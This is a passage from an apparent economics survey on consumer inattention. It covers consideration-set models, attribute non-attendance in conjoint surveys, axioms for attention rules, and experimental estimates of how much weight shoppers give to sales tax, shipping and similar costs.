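Abaluck and Adams-Prassl (2021), in *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?*, use a similar idea to study which options people consider when choosing one from a menu. An option that someone doesn't consider is like a missed row in the washing machine table. They assume that anyone who considers an option sees all its relevant attributes.

In the simplest version of their model, people are either "asleep" and keep the option they already have, or "awake" and compare everything. Suppose 20 percent of an insurer's customers are awake and half of those prefer a rival plan, so 10 percent of all customers switch. If the rival cuts its price by $100, 60 percent of the awake customers prefer it, and 12 percent of all customers switch. If the old plan instead becomes $100 more expensive, the awake customers respond the same way, but the increase also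 wakes others. This raises the share awake to 25 percent, so 15 percent of all customers switch. If everyone were always awake, the two price changes would have the same effect, so the ratio of 15 to 12 shows that the share awake grew by a quarter.

This again determines only a proportional change. To find out how many people consider other plans, Abaluck and Adams-Prassl assume that everyone would do so if the old plan became expensive enough, and work backwards from there. In practice, they assume the share follows a particular S-shaped curve, so they need much less variation in prices.

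The researchers checked the method with 149 Yale students, who each made 50 choices from random subsets of ten goods from the university bookstore. More expensive goods were more likely to appear on the screen, so students bought them more often and seemed less sensitive to price than they were. As a result, a standard model that assumed students always saw all ten goods found less than a third of the true effect of price. The consideration model used the same choices, without any record of what had been on the screen, and came within about 15 percent of the right figure. This shows that the estimation works when people miss options in the way the model assumes, but not that real inattention follows that pattern, since the researchers wrote the program that hid the goods.

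They then studied 79,286 older Americans choosing prescription drug insurance under Medicare Part D in 2008 and 2009. On average, people had about 12 plans to choose from, and 94 percent kept the one they had. Decisions to switch were almost three times as sensitive to the premium of a person's own plan as to those of rival plans. A model in which everyone considers every plan can explain so little switching only if changing plans is as unpleasant as losing $1,224. A model that allows people to consider only their current plan puts the figure at $287 and implies that only 15 percent looked beyond that plan in a given year.

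The two figures lead to opposite advice on whether to move people automatically into cheaper plans and let them opt out. If switching costs $1,224, people will either opt out or lose by staying in the new plan. With a cost of $287, Abaluck and Adams-Prassl find large benefits from moving those who would save at least $300, but almost none on average from moving everyone. Nobody had tried the policy when they wrote, so they could not compare the prediction with an outcome.

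#### Where the symmetry test fails

Asymmetric responses can have other causes. *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare* (Bhattacharya and Martin, 2026) gives an example in which everyone considers every option, but an extra dollar is worth more to people who choose the first option than to those who choose the second. If it is worth 50 percent more, then 50 percent more people switch from the first option to the second when the first's price rises than switch the other way when the second's price rises by the same amount. Compensating people for the price change, as in the Slutsky matrix, would restore the symmetry in this example, but Abaluck and Adams-Prassl work with uncompensated choices. Their method therefore requires a dollar to be worth the same whichever option a person picks, which seems reasonable for drug plans but less so for houses.

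Symmetric responses to price changes don't prove that people consider every option. If people overlook some options for reasons unrelated to price, such as placement on a bottom shelf, price changes don't lead anyone to consider more options, and the responses stay symmetric.

A more basic limitation is that the test cannot detect when people underweight the same attribute equally in every option. Suppose every buyer gives electricity cost a weight of 0.4 for every machine. A rise in A's electricity cost then moves as many buyers to B as an equal rise in B's moves to A, because the weight shrinks both effects equally. The test works for apples and pears because each price has its own weight.

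Inattention can sometimes be detected by comparing two attributes that people ought to value equally, such as premiums and expected out-of-pocket costs, which are both amounts of money. In the full-consideration model, people gave a dollar of out-of-pocket costs only a third as much weight as a dollar of premium. In the limited-consideration model, out-of-pocket costs clearly affected which plans people considered but had almost no effect on their choices among those plans. It would be odd for people to use a cost to draw up a shortlist and then disregard it, so we trust the model's overall picture of inattention more than its division of each attribute's effect between the two stages. No such comparison exists for attributes such as noise, because nobody knows how much a given person ought to mind an extra decibel.

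### Surveys in which researchers choose the attributes

Researchers often use conjoint surveys to estimate how much people value a one-decibel change in noise. Respondents choose between invented options whose attributes the researcher varies independently. This at least ensures that respondents have the information in front of them when they choose.

Many respondents seem to ignore some of the attributes, a behavior called attribute non-attendance. Researchers can model this by asking respondents afterwards which attributes they ignored and setting the weights on those attributes to zero. They can also estimate hidden groups of respondents from their choices. Each group gives zero weight to a different set of attributes, and everyone who uses an attribute gives it the same weight. Five attributes allow 32 such groups, so researchers usually include only a few.

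Both approaches improve on a single average weight, which would describe neither the people who use an attribute nor those who don't. But a zero weight, like a small one, could reflect either a lack of attention or a lack of interest. The group that gives noise no weight may include people who skipped that line of the table and people who don't mind noise because they are hard of hearing. Asking people whether they ignored an attribute helps only if they can tell the difference, and someone who says she ignored it may mean that it mattered little to her. Capon and Kuhn's method of separately asking people how they feel about each attribute would help.

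The weight a person gives an attribute can also change from one question to the next. In *Differential Attention to Attributes in Utility-Theoretic Choice Models*, Cameron and DeShazo derive the benefit of considering one more attribute from the loss a person would expect from ignoring it. Suppose a difference in noise could never be worth more than $60 to a buyer. If one machine is $200 cheaper and otherwise similar, she has no reason to read about noise. If it is only $30 cheaper, noise could change her choice. Her choice can reveal her taste for quiet only in the second case, even though that taste is the same in both.

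Cameron and DeShazo tested this on a survey about programmes that reduce health risks. They found that respondents' attention depended on the mix of attribute levels in each question, and that models without this effect can misestimate the value of some attributes. They present the application as a proof of concept. The approach is promising because it suggests a way to separate w from m. Researchers can vary something that should affect attention but not tastes, then see which of the two changes. *Random Utility and Limited Consideration* did this for whole options by varying how much effort it took to consider them. Consideration changed across these conditions, but the study could not reject the hypothesis that preferences stayed the same.

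Fu and Li (2025), in *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment*, argue that surveys can also make people give too much attention to the few attributes they list. In their model the weights add up to 1, so equally weighted attributes would each get half the weight in a survey with two attributes but a tenth in a real decision with ten. They predict that an attribute's effect will shrink or even reverse as researchers add others, and report support for this from existing surveys and their own. They also cite research in which voters punished corruption in a survey but not when given the same information about their own mayor. Attention may not be the reason, since rejecting an imaginary politician has no real consequences. Still, weights from a short survey may reflect what people care about more closely than what they will consider in a shop.

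### Two rules with axioms

Decision theorists write down a rule that separates attention from taste, then ask which patterns of choice would confirm it. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Bhowmik, 2026) does this for two rules. In both, a person ranks the options on each attribute, and each attribute has an attention parameter γ (gamma) of at most 1. She can also choose none of the options.

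Under the multiplicative rule, the best option on an attribute gets a score of γ, and the others share the remaining 1 − γ equally. The probability of choosing an option is the product of its scores. Under the additive rule, the worst of three options on an attribute gets one point, the next two and the best three. An option's score is γ times its share of the six points, and the probability of choosing it is the average of its scores.

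In their example, γ is 0.6 for one attribute and 0.9 for the other. The two attributes could be the screen and the camera of three phones.

| | Rank on screen | Rank on camera | Multiplicative rule | Additive rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone X | 1 | 2 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Phone Y | 2 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.325 |
| Phone Z | 3 | 3 | 0.01 | 0.125 |
| No phone | | | 0.78 | 0.25 |

For Y, the multiplicative rule gives 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. The additive rule gives 0.325, the average of 0.6 × 2/6 and 0.9 × 3/6.

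Basu Mallik and colleagues interpret the high chance of buying nothing under the multiplicative rule as the effect of conflicting attributes and mental load. Under this rule, even a phone that is the best on ten attributes, each with a γ of 0.9, sells only 35 percent of the time. Making another attribute relevant can never raise the chance of buying a phone, even if the phone is also the best on that attribute.

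#### Context effects

The rules also differ in how a decoy changes the probabilities. If only X and Y are available, the additive rule gives X a probability of 0.35 and Y 0.40. Adding a decoy that X beats on both attributes but Y beats only on the camera lowers X's probability to 0.30 and Y's to 0.275, so X overtakes Y. This reversal happens whenever γ for the screen is less than γ for the camera but more than half of it. Under the multiplicative rule, a decoy can reverse the order only if it also changes which attributes are relevant.

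Basu Mallik and colleagues call this reversal the attraction effect, but it is weaker than the one in the classic experiments because X's probability falls from 0.35 to 0.30 instead of rising. X overtakes Y only because Y's probability falls further. With two original options, the additive rule can never raise X's probability.

Neither rule can make a compromise option the most popular. Under the multiplicative rule, a phone that is second on both attributes never gets the top score. Under the additive rule, its probability of being chosen is halfway between those of the two extreme phones, so it can't be higher than both.

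#### What the axioms require

The axioms make these differences testable. Suppose an experimenter records how often people choose Y when only the screen matters, when only the camera matters, and when both do. The third frequency is the product of the first two under the multiplicative rule and their average under the additive rule. Basu Mallik and colleagues prove that each rule holds exactly when choices satisfy a full set of such conditions, and that the choices then determine every ranking and every γ.

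The data have to be unusually rich. A full test requires choices from every menu under every set of relevant attributes. Measuring the parameters requires only choices between two options and decisions about whether to take a single option, with one relevant attribute at a time. Basu Mallik and colleagues suggest that online shops have such data because customers filter products by attribute. But a customer who filters phones by camera can still see the price, and her choice of filter already shows what she is paying attention to.

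Even with ideal data, separating attention from taste requires a strong axiom. The probability γ that a person takes an option when it is the only one available and only one attribute matters must be the same for every option. A phone with a terrible camera must therefore sell as often on its own as one with an excellent camera. These rules treat tastes only as rankings, without measuring how strong they are, and γ has to account for everything else. The additive rule also requires that, when only one attribute matters, people choose the better of two options exactly twice as often as the worse one, however large the difference. Both conditions are easy to test and seem unlikely to hold.

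### Judging whether people are better off

Economists don't always have to separate tastes from attention to measure how much a price change hurts buyers. Bhattacharya and Martin prove that demand alone reveals this if people overlook some options but the set they consider stays the same. Suppose the price of machine A rises from $500 to $530 and B still costs $560. Compensation of $10 would be enough for exactly those buyers who would choose B if B cost $550 and A still cost $500. The rest would need more. Someone who would not choose B even at $530, with A at $500, loses the full $30, whether she dislikes B or has never noticed it.

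Bhattacharya and Martin's theorem covers overlooked options, but only for changes in prices. It can still put bounds on the losses if people consider fewer options as prices rise. It does not cover policies that make people notice new options, because the benefits of those policies depend on whether people had disliked the options or overlooked them.

Ignored attributes are harder to handle, because the theorem assumes that people pick the best of the options they consider. The inattentive washing machine buyer considered both machines and picked the one that was worse for her. The amount she would pay to keep machine A is therefore a poor guide to how much she would lose without it.

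The same problem affects estimates of the harm from taxes. Gabaix points out that when buyers respond weakly to a tax because they don't fully notice it, economists can wrongly conclude that they are insensitive to price. Suppose fully attentive buyers would purchase 10 fewer units of a good for every dollar of tax, but a $2 tax added at the till reduces sales by only 8 units. An economist who assumes full attention would estimate the loss from these forgone purchases as ½ × 8 × $2 = $8. This excludes the tax people pay on what they still buy.

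If every buyer has an attention weight of 0.4, they all respond to the $2 tax as if it were 80 cents. The purchases they give up were worth at most 80 cents more to them than the pre-tax price, so the loss is ½ × 8 × $0.80 = $3.20. If instead 40 percent of buyers notice the whole tax and the rest notice none of it, total sales are the same, but the forgone purchases were worth up to $2 more than the pre-tax price, so the loss is ½ × 8 × $2 = $8.

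## Measured attention in the laboratory and in markets

Economists can measure attention weights in real markets by comparing how people respond to two costs that ought to count equally, such as a dollar of sales tax and a dollar on the price tag. The attention weight is the response to the less visible cost divided by the response to the more visible one.

### Taxes, shipping, mileage and fuel

Most American shops leave sales tax off the price tag and add it at the till. In 2009 Raj Chetty, Adam Looney and Kory Kroft published two estimates of how much weight shoppers give it. They estimated that grocery shoppers responded to the tax 0.35 times as strongly as to tag prices, and that beer buyers responded to it 0.06 times as strongly as to excise tax, which the tag price includes. Taubinsky and Rees-Jones (2018), in *Attention Variation and Welfare*, put the standard errors at about 0.18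 for groceries and 0.67 for beer, so beer buyers could be ignoring the tax completely or taking full account of it.

Taubinsky and Rees-Jones ran a larger test online with 2,998 people. Each person moved a slider to show the highest tag price at which they would buy each of twenty household products, such as cleaning supplies. Everyone did this twice, with no tax in the second round. In the first round, one group paid no tax, another paid their city's normal sales tax, and a third paid triple that rate. Some participants received a $20 budget, and the researchers carried out one of their choices.

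Suppose someone would pay up to $10 for a product without tax, and her local rate is 7.3 percent. If she fully accounts for the tax, the highest tag price she would accept is $9.32. On average, people facing the normal tax responded as if it were only a quarter of its size, which would raise that limit to $9.82. Such a small response is hard to measure because valuations fell between the rounds even in the group that never paid tax. That fall averaged 42 cents, while a quarter of the tax on a typical valuation of $6 is only 11 cents. Taubinsky and Rees-Jones subtract this drift by assuming it was the same in every group. The resulting weight on the tax is 0.25, with a standard error of about 0.1.

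When asked, 52 percent of participants gave the tax rate exactly, and 85 percent came within one percentage point. A shopper who filled in her city's usual tax by default would respond to that tax fully, because her default would be correct. Responding to a quarter of the tax looks more like neglecting it than relying on a default.

Shoppers also differ a great deal in how much weight they give the tax. Gabaix lists a lower bound of 0.13 for the variance of the weights in this experiment. The variance would be 0.19 if a quarter of shoppers took full account of the tax and the rest ignored it. As in the earlier example of a $2 tax, such differences add to the harm a tax does. For a small tax, the loss is proportional to the average of m², which is 0.06 if everyone has a weight of 0.25 but 0.19 if the weights have the same mean and a variance of 0.13. The variation therefore makes the estimated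 loss about three times as large.

#### Other costs that buyers underweight

In a similar comparison, Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan auctioned CDs on eBay and varied the split of the minimum total between the reserve price and shipping. Bidders who took full account of shipping would lower their bids by a dollar for every dollar of shipping, leaving the seller's total revenue unchanged. The revenues imply weights on shipping of 0.82 in one set of auctions and 0.55 in another. In a later experiment with iPods, revenue rose by more than the extra shipping fee. Taken literally, this implies a negative weight, as if bidders liked paying for shipping, and Gabaix records it as zero.

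Nicola Lacetera, Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor measured used-car buyers' attention to the mileage digits after the first. In their model, a buyer sees the leading digit and gives the remainder a weight of m, which they estimate at 0.69. A car with 39,999 miles then seems to have about 36,900, but with one more mile it seems to have 40,000. The price should therefore drop suddenly at each multiple of 10,000. The size of the drop can be used to estimate m, but not the default remainder that buyers assume before looking at the other digits. If that default were an average of 5,000 miles instead of zero, every car would seem to have a bit more mileage and the drop would be just as large.

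The evidence on fuel is less consistent. A car buyer who fully counts fuel costs would pay a dollar more for a car that saves her a dollar of fuel in present value. Hunt Allcott and Nathan Wozny estimate that buyers give fuel costs 0.76 times as much weight as the car's price, whereas Meghan Busse, Christopher Knittel and Florian Zettelmeyer could not rule out equal weights. These estimates depend on the rate at which economists discount future fuel costs. Suppose a car saves $100 of fuel a year for ten years. If a fully attentive buyer discounts the future at 11 percent a year, an economist who assumes 5 percent would estimate her attention weight at 0.76.

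Gabaix collected these results and calculated how large each less visible part was relative to the rest.

| Purchase | Less visible part | Relative size | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | Future fuel costs | 58% | 0.76 |
| CDs on eBay | Shipping | 38% | 0.82 |
| CDs on eBay | Shipping | 24% | 0.55 |
| Household products | Triple sales tax | 22% | 0.48 |
| Used cars | Mileage after the first digit | 10% | 0.69 |
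| Groceries | Sales tax | 7% | 0.35 |
| Household products | Sales tax | 7% | 0.25 |
| Beer | Sales tax | 4% | 0.06 |
| iPods on eBay | Shipping | 3% | 0 |

His list also includes two estimates of how fully share prices react immediately to company earnings, 0.54 in general and 0.41 for announcements on Fridays. The average of all eleven estimates is 0.44. Larger costs tend to get more weight, as theories of costly attention predict, but the estimates also differ in the product, the buyers and the method. The estimate for mileage is well above the trend, and Gabaix suspects this is because a used car involves a lot of money. A better test would vary only the stakes.

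### When more is at stake

In Taubinsky and Rees-Jones's experiment, the average weight people gave the tax rose from 0.25 at the normal tax to 0.48 when it was tripled (p = 0.01). The same person also gave the tax about 0.10 more weight on products she valued at $5 to $10 than on those she valued at less than $5, although the weight did not clearly rise further above $10.

Some of the increase could come from surprise at an unusually high tax, which would wear off. But people might pay even more attention once they got used to the new rate. Earlier experiments had mixed results. One with 227 Princeton students found no significant difference in attention between an 8 percent and a 22 percent tax, but it was too small to rule out an increase like this one.

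The increase is much smaller than the sparse max predicts. Under a linear penalty with a fixed κ, tripling the tax should cut the neglected fraction to a ninth, from 0.75 to 0.08, and raise the weight to 0.92. A quadratic penalty predicts a weight of 0.75. One explanation is that κ differs between people. Some shoppers may already count the normal tax in full while others ignore even the triple tax, and neither group would respond to the change. The result is therefore stronger evidence against a single κ for everyone than against attention costs in general.

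Morrison and Taubinsky (2019), in *Rules of Thumb and Attention Elasticities*, studied these differences between people. In their model, each shopper has a rough guess of what the tax adds and can work out the exact amount with effort. When the tax triples, she gains little from that effort if her guess is nearly right, but more if it is far too low. They had 1,545 people shop in three online "stores", one with no tax, one with the normal tax and one with triple the normal tax, and sorted them by how strongly they seemed to respond.

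| | Weight, normal tax | Weight, triple tax | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-attention group | 1.04 | 1.20 | +0.16 |
| Low-attention group | 0.25 | 0.64 | +0.39 |

As predicted, the differences between people persisted and the low-attention group adjusted more. Morrison and Taubinsky conclude that inattention is deliberate and that people who don't think about the tax use rules of thumb, which vary widely. The weight of 1.20 supports part of this conclusion, because the average could not exceed 1 if everyone either counted the tax correctly or missed it. But the weight does not fit the rest of the theory well. The high-attention group was almost exactly right at the normal tax, and thinking harder about the triple tax should have kept it accurate, but it overreacted by 20 percent.

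#### Paying for reminders

People can also pay for help with attention, such as a reminder. Researchers can test whether they pay the right amount without measuring how much effort attention takes. Suppose someone earns $10 for returning a form on time, and she does so 60 percent of the time without a reminder and 90 percent with one. If the reward rises to $11, the reminder should become about 30 cents more valuable to her, because she earns the extra dollar 30 percentage points more often. This holds however hard it is for her to remember, as long as she chooses her effort well. If she would pay only 10 cents more, she probably underestimates how much the reminder helps.

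*Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (Caplin, Martin and colleagues, 2026) mentions a 2023 study by Bronchetti and colleagues among those that combine willingness to pay for attention aids with varying incentives. How much people should pay for an aid depends on how well it works. Gabaix notes that reminders to save money or take medicine usually have small effects. He suggests that a text message may not shift attention much, so a small effect does not show that people were already attentive.

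### Testing for a fixed capacity

Researchers can also test whether people have a fixed capacity for attention in each decision by raising the reward. If they do, then in a task with two equally likely answers and the same reward for getting either right, accuracy should not depend on the size of the reward. With fixed capacity, any method that a person could use to do better for a large reward is also available for a small one.

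Caplin and colleagues apply this test to earlier experiments. In one, 52 people judged whether 49 or 51 of the 100 balls on a screen were red. A correct answer gave them a chance of winning $40, and as that chance rose from 5 to 95 percent, accuracy rose from 67 to 75 percent. In another, people judged which of two shapes was more common, and accuracy rose from 63 to 68 percent as the chance of winning $10 rose from 1 to 32 percent. In a third, people counted about 40 dots, and accuracy again rose with the reward. Caplin and colleagues reject a fixed capacity in all three tasks.

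They could not reject it when people judged the size of an angle or checked how many of seven equations were correct. Looking at an angle for longer may not help much. Accuracy on the equations was already 83 percent at the lowest reward, which left less room for improvement.

These results are evidence against a fixed capacity for each question, but people could still have a fixed amount of attention for the whole session. Someone who answers 200 questions might save her effort for those with high rewards, and her accuracy would then rise with the reward even if her total attention never changed. An experimenter could test for this by raising every reward in the session at once.

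### Coins, coloured boxes and a lottery

The tax studies compare two costs at a time. *Inattention, Information Provision, and (Failures of) Revealed Preference* (Conlon, 2025) measured responses to eight attributes, all of which convert to money. The 590 participants each made 80 choices between two options, and one of them determined their bonus.

Option A paid a sum that varied around 40 cents, plus a lottery that paid $1 or $2, depending on the participant, if five dice added up to 12 or less. Option B had six attributes: a number of pennies, a number of nickels, a number of dimes and three coloured boxes. Before the choices began, participants ranked three colours for each box. Their favourite was worth 20 cents, the second 10 cents and the last nothing. The total value of each type of coin could also vary by up to 20 cents, so coins and boxes mattered almost equally. One of the six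 attributes, chosen at random, kept the same value throughout.

For someone who always picked the more valuable option, adding 10 cents to any attribute of an option would raise the chance of choosing it by about 13 percentage points, because 10 cents changes the choice only when the options are close in value. In the first 20 choices, participants responded very unequally to the different attributes.

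| Attribute | Response to 10 cents | Compared with the sure payment |
|---|---|---|
| Sure payment (Option A) | 12.8 points | |
| Coins (Option B) | 9.6 points | 25% weaker |
| Coloured boxes (Option B) | 4.5 points | 65% weaker |
| Lottery (Option A) | 1.4 points | 89% weaker |

Ignorance of the values doesn't explain the gaps. At the end, 74 percent of participants correctly gave the value of every coin and colour, and the responses within this group were similar. The lottery figure is the least reliable because it compares different people and depends on the odds they said they expected. Even without the lottery, an economist who interpreted the responses as preferences would conclude that people care only half as much about money from boxes as about money from coins.

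#### Reminders of what people already knew

From the 21st choice on, most participants saw a message about one attribute of Option B, such as "Remember, 12 pennies add $0.12!" Conlon had told them that the computer picked the attribute at random and that it was no more likely to matter than the others. They had to answer a question to show they understood this. The message still raised the response to that attribute by 69 percent, and by 77 percent among participants who knew all the values.

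Responses to the other attributes fell by about 10 percent. Together, these losses offset three quarters of the gain, and the sum of all responses did not change significantly. Conlon takes this as a sign of a roughly fixed attention budget. The table shows that the average combines different results for coins and boxes.

| Message about | Response without it | Response with it | Change in the sum of all responses | Change in demand for Option B |
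|---|---|---|---|---|
| A coin | 10.1 | 12.2 | −3.4 (p = 0.14) | +1.3 points |
| A box | 4.7 | 13.2 | +5.9 (p = 0.02) | +4.1 points |
| Either | 7.4 | 12.5 | +1.4 (p = 0.43) | +2.2 points |

A message about a box raised total attention, while one about a coin may have lowered it. So attention to one attribute seems to come partly at the expense of others, but the total isn't strictly fixed.

#### Neglect or an average value

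The last column is evidence about the default, the value people assume for a box they don't attend to. A box is worth 10 cents on average. If the default is also 10 cents, the average perceived value is 10 cents at any attention weight, and a message that raises the weight should not make Option B more popular overall. If the default is zero, the average perceived value is only 3.5 cents at a weight of 0.35, and more attention raises it, making Option B more attractive. Demand for Option B did rise, so the default must be below 10 cents, though not necessarily zero.

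Participants might instead have underestimated the boxes' value, though they knew that each colour was equally likely and had already made 20 choices. A cheerful message about Option B might simply have made people like it more, but this can't explain the whole pattern, because demand rose most for the boxes, where the response to the attribute also rose most.

A second experiment, with 211 people, supports the same conclusion. Option B was the better choice 70 percent of the time, but without messages participants chose it only 41 percent of the time. People who ignore parts of Option B, treating them as zero, would undervalue it in this way. Focusing theory also predicts some of this error, since Option A offered its money in one sum and Option B in six small ones, but it doesn't explain why redundant messages reduced mistakes.

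#### Bad news that raised demand

In the last 20 choices, Conlon reminded some participants of the lottery, which the screen had not shown until then. One group saw a message saying that Option A came with a chance to win the extra prize. Another group saw the same message with the odds of winning, 10 percent. This was bad news because participants had estimated the odds at 27 percent on average.

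The neutral reminder, which left out the odds, raised demand for Option A by 9.1 points, while the message with the odds raised it by 5.1 points. The bad news about the odds therefore lowered demand by 4 points, less than the reminder alone raised it.

As a rough example, a participant who expects a 27 percent chance of winning $1 values the lottery at 27 cents. If she gives it an attention weight of 0.11, it adds only 3 cents to her perceived value of Option A. The message lowers the lottery's value to 10 cents, but if it also raises her attention weight to 0.5, the lottery adds 5 cents. An economist who saw only that her demand rose as her expected odds fell might conclude that she dislikes winning money.

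Both messages raised demand by about 8 points even among participants who already had the odds right. If these participants had already been using their own estimate of the lottery's value, a reminder that confirmed it would not have changed demand, so the increase is further evidence of neglect.

### Recovering preferences with parallel experiments

Economists often estimate how much people value an attribute by giving them information about it. Comparing people who get information with people who get none can mislead, as the lottery shows, because the two groups differ in attention as well as beliefs. Many researchers therefore give both groups information but vary its content. One group might read that a box adds 20 cents and the other that it adds nothing. Attention to the box is then the same in both groups, so the estimated preference at least has the right sign.

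The estimated size of a preference can still be badly wrong, because a preference is always relative to something else. To measure how much people value boxes compared with coins, the economist has to divide the response to boxes by the response to coins. If only one of them comes with a message, the two get different amounts of attention, which can distort the ratio.

Conlon solves this by running two such experiments in parallel, one with messages about a box and one with messages about a coin. He compares the response to the box in the first with the response to the coin in the second. In the notation of the last section, each response is proportional to w × m. If the messages raise m to the same level for both attributes, m cancels and the ratio of the responses equals the ratio of the w's. In his experiment the correct ratio is 100 percent, because a cent from a box is worth the same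 as a cent from a coin.

| Method | Estimated value of boxes relative to coins |
|---|---|
| Responses without messages | 53% |
| Messages about a coin only | 31% |
| Messages about a box only | 147% |
| Parallel experiments | 110% |

The parallel estimate is not significantly different from 100 percent (p = 0.27). Among participants who knew all the values, the estimate is about 120 percent, and the difference from 100 percent is close to significant (p = 0.07), so the messages may not have raised attention to exactly the same level.

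For the washing machines, a researcher could tell one group how loud each machine is and another group what each costs to run, then compare their responses. But she could not check that the messages drew equal attention, because she would need to know the true preference, which is what she is trying to find out. A decibel figure may mean less to people than a sum of money even when they are looking straight at it. The method should work best for attributes that are about equally easy to understand.

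### Processing costs that depend on the display

Conlon's results fit the sparse max in one respect, since people responded most strongly to the sure payment, which varied most and therefore mattered most. But the sure payment was also a single number in large type, already in dollars, so it would have been the easiest attribute to use even if it had varied less. Comparing coins with boxes separates these explanations better. Both varied by the same amounts, but people responded twice as strongly to coins.

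None of the theories that base attention only on payoffs explains that gap. Rational inattention wrongly predicts equal responses. Focusing and relative thinking both depend on the range of an attribute's values, which was nearly the same for coins and boxes. People responded slightly less to each cent when an attribute had larger values, which fits relative thinking better than focusing, but the effect was small. Conlon finds salience theory more promising, at least in its newer form, because it allows for prominent displays, distraction and neglect.

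He also suggests that a cost theory could fit if some attributes were easier to process than others. A participant has to remember what a gold box is worth, whereas anyone who grew up with dimes knows their value. If the sure payment and the coins share one attention cost under the linear penalty, the cost for boxes would have to be about 2.3 times as high to produce the responses in the table. Because this higher cost is calculated from the weaker response to boxes, it only restates that response, as the separate κs and λs did in earlier sections.

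But researchers can use the same costs to predict new choices. If Conlon tripled all the sums of money, the penalty formula would give coins a weight of 0.97 and boxes 0.93, and the gap between them would almost disappear. The tripled sales tax suggests the gap would close more slowly. Researchers could also estimate the costs separately by timing how long people take to convert a colour or a handful of nickels into cents, much as Bettman and colleagues timed readings and additions. If those times predicted the attention weights in a different group of people, the cost account would explain the gap.

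Conlon's messages already provide a partial test. "A gold top box adds $0.20" does the conversion for the participant, while the message about 12 pennies saves her almost no work. A processing cost can therefore explain why messages about boxes had the larger effect. When the message disappeared after 20 choices, people still responded to its attribute almost as strongly as those who could still see it, perhaps because they had learned the value by heart. But when a message about another attribute replaced it, the response to the first attribute fell back to what it would have been without any message. A processing cost does not explain this drop as easily, because people are unlikely to have forgotten what a gold box was worth when the new message appeared. The original message must therefore also have worked by directing their attention.
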